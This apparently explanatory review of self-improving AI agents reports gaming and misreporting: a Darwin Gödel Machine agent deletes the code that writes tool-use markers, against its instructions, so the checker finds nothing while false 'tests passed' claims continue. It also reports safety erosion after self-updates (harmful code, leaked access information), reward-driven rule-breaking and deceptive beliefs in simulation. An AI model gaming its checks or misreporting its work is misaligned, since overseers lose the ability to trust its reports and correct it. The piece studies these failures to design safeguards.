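The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes its software but does not change the model's weights. It started with one simple programming agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads its test records, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.

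In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a kind of false report. When given very long input, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the software added markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had been imitating a tool's output.

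One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 with honest improvements, such as deleting imitated output from its replies. Another got a perfect score after two rounds of changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model no longer saw the markers, so it could not copy them and the checker found nothing, but the false reports continued.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code did not prevent the cheating because the checker relied on records that the agent's own code produced. A gate's inputs therefore need protection as well as its code, for instance by having the operating system record each command where the agent can't alter the record.

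*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a similar division for agents that write their own tests. The agent can keep revising its tests, but an audit it can't see compares each new version with the current one before deployment.

An agent can be good at programming and still make poor changes to itself, so even an accurate score may be a poor predictor of how later generations perform. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites results from a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in which an agent's own score correlated only weakly (0.27 to 0.44) with the quality of its descendants.

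### Drift over repeated updates

The chain of updates that lowers a system's true score while raising its measured score was a mathematical construction, but experiments have found similar declines in safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it for harmful code.

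| | Before the three rounds | After the three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Harmful requests carried out successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The weights stayed the same, so the saved strategies in the agent's input must have caused the change. The experiment doesn't show whether their content caused the damage or whether any long text about programming would have had a similar effect. Either way, engineers could undo the change by deleting the saved strategies.

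Changes to the weights are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues also studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. They measured the model's safety every ten steps for 200 steps, and it gradually declined. After training itself on its failures, a computer-using agent began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Nobody had added harmful examples to the training in either case.

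Rewards can speed up the decline. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially well-behaved agents moved towards breaking their rules when doing so repeatedly brought higher rewards, and that current training methods gave only limited protection. *SEABench* (2026) pairs each self-updating agent with a copy that doesn't update. In one case, the updated agent disclosed access information that the copy kept private, which shows that the updates, not the task, caused the problem.

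A stricter gate reduces such failures but also misses more improvements. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of harmful updates that a system accepted from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of improvements it missed rose from zero to 16.5%. The losses were concentrated in a few lines of development, so average performance could improve while one line deteriorated badly. People who monitor such a system should check the worst lines as well as the average.

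### Evaluators that go out of date

A test that works for one version may fail for a later one. *SEAR* (2026) describes a robot agent, run by Claude Opus, that had to write its own check for whether it had placed an object correctly. It tuned the check on 16 attempts. Nothing had moved in the three that failed, so the agent had no example of a failure after something moved. It saved the check and never tested it again. The check later approved 699 attempts, and 91% of those approvals were wrong.

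The agent also used the check to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try. This run succeeded at 4.6% of its tasks, while two otherwise identical runs without the faulty check reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Some of that gap may be luck, since runs with identical setups often differed widely, so the 91% error rate is much clearer evidence than the gap.

That check was poor from the start, but a good check can also become outdated. Luo and colleagues describe a robot learning to pick things up. At first it mostly misses, so a sensor that detects lifting is a good measure of success. Later it lifts nearly everything but crushes some of it, and the same sensor counts the crushed objects as successes. In one study they cite, a robot trained inside a learned simulation of the world, and its simulated reward kept rising while its success on real hardware fell.

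Updating the evaluator creates a different problem, because a higher score may then mean a better system or a more lenient grader. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving old versions of both and scoring every combination. Suppose a company obtains these results for the share of safe answers:

| | First grader | Latest grader |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the system | 90% | 97% |
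| Latest version of the system | 85% | 94% |

Each grader, when used on both versions, shows that the system has become less safe. If the company had graded each version only with the grader in use at the time, it would have seen an apparent improvement from 90% to 94%, because the new grader is more lenient with both versions.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that updates its evaluator periodically. The system keeps one evaluator fixed for a set period while it develops challengers. A challenger replaces the evaluator only if it does better on separate examples with known answers, and the system then discards the scores that depended on the old evaluator. Luo and colleagues report that an agent developed this way solved 23 of 28 new programming tasks (82.1%), against 21 (75.0%) with a fixed evaluator. This difference comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence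 that the method improves performance. The stronger reason to use the method is that the system cannot control the known answers.

### Can an aligned model keep its successor aligned?

Optimists hope that each well-behaved model will help make the next one at least as well-behaved. A model can read millions of training examples, which people can't, and it can write new ones. The best evidence for this view comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and added text, written by older models, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The added text made up about 1% of the total.

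They then gave the new models questions with one acceptable and one harmful answer. One question asked whether a model designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly to the model's own values. The added text reduced the share of harmful answers from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had generated no matching text. The benefit persisted after later training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added text chose the harmful answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

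Text about badly behaved AI did much less damage. The same amount raised the share of harmful answers only from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions, and not at all on the second. These are also two-option questions, with the same limits as Hao and Ho's. Tice and colleagues also directed the older models closely, by deciding what the text should portray. The result shows that models can produce useful training material for a successor when people set the aim, but not that a model can be trusted to set it.

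Pessimists expect small errors to build up over generations. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models as collections of "beliefs". Each belief has a test score and a true value, and models with higher scores leave more descendants. A deceptive belief scores well but does harm. If scores and values follow normal distributions centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is

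1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Even with a correlation of 0.8, this is about 10%. Selection can't remove a harmful belief that scores as well as a good one. In another version, Eicher drew 10% of beliefs from a deceptive group, and deceptive beliefs grew to about 32% of the population. Part of that increase comes from how beliefs were counted, because the final figure can include harmful beliefs from a group labelled neutral. The simulation contains no real language models, so it illustrates how errors could accumulate but not how fast they do.

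Whether errors build up depends largely on what developers compare each new model with. Suppose every generation drifts another 2 percentage points from the specification, and the developers then correct half of whatever gap they measure. If they measure against the original specification, the gap left after each correction never exceeds 2 points. If they measure only against the previous model, they see the latest 2 points and correct one of them, so the gap grows by a point each generation and reaches 20 after 20 generations. Milawa's designers avoided the same problem by requiring every new checker to be faithful to the first.

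This favours the optimists only for faults that the tests can detect. A trait that passes through number lists and appears only under certain standing instructions could drift by the full 2 points each time, with no correction. An old model is also a poor judge of faults it shares with its successor. Developers can reduce both risks by using an unrelated model to check the data and grades, and by keeping early models and evaluators for comparison. Better checks also helped in Eicher's simulations, where deception fell significantly only when the evaluators improved and the tests changed over time. Repairs also need testing over several generations, and a survey that Pu and colleagues discuss found only limited evidence so far that repairs last in later systems.
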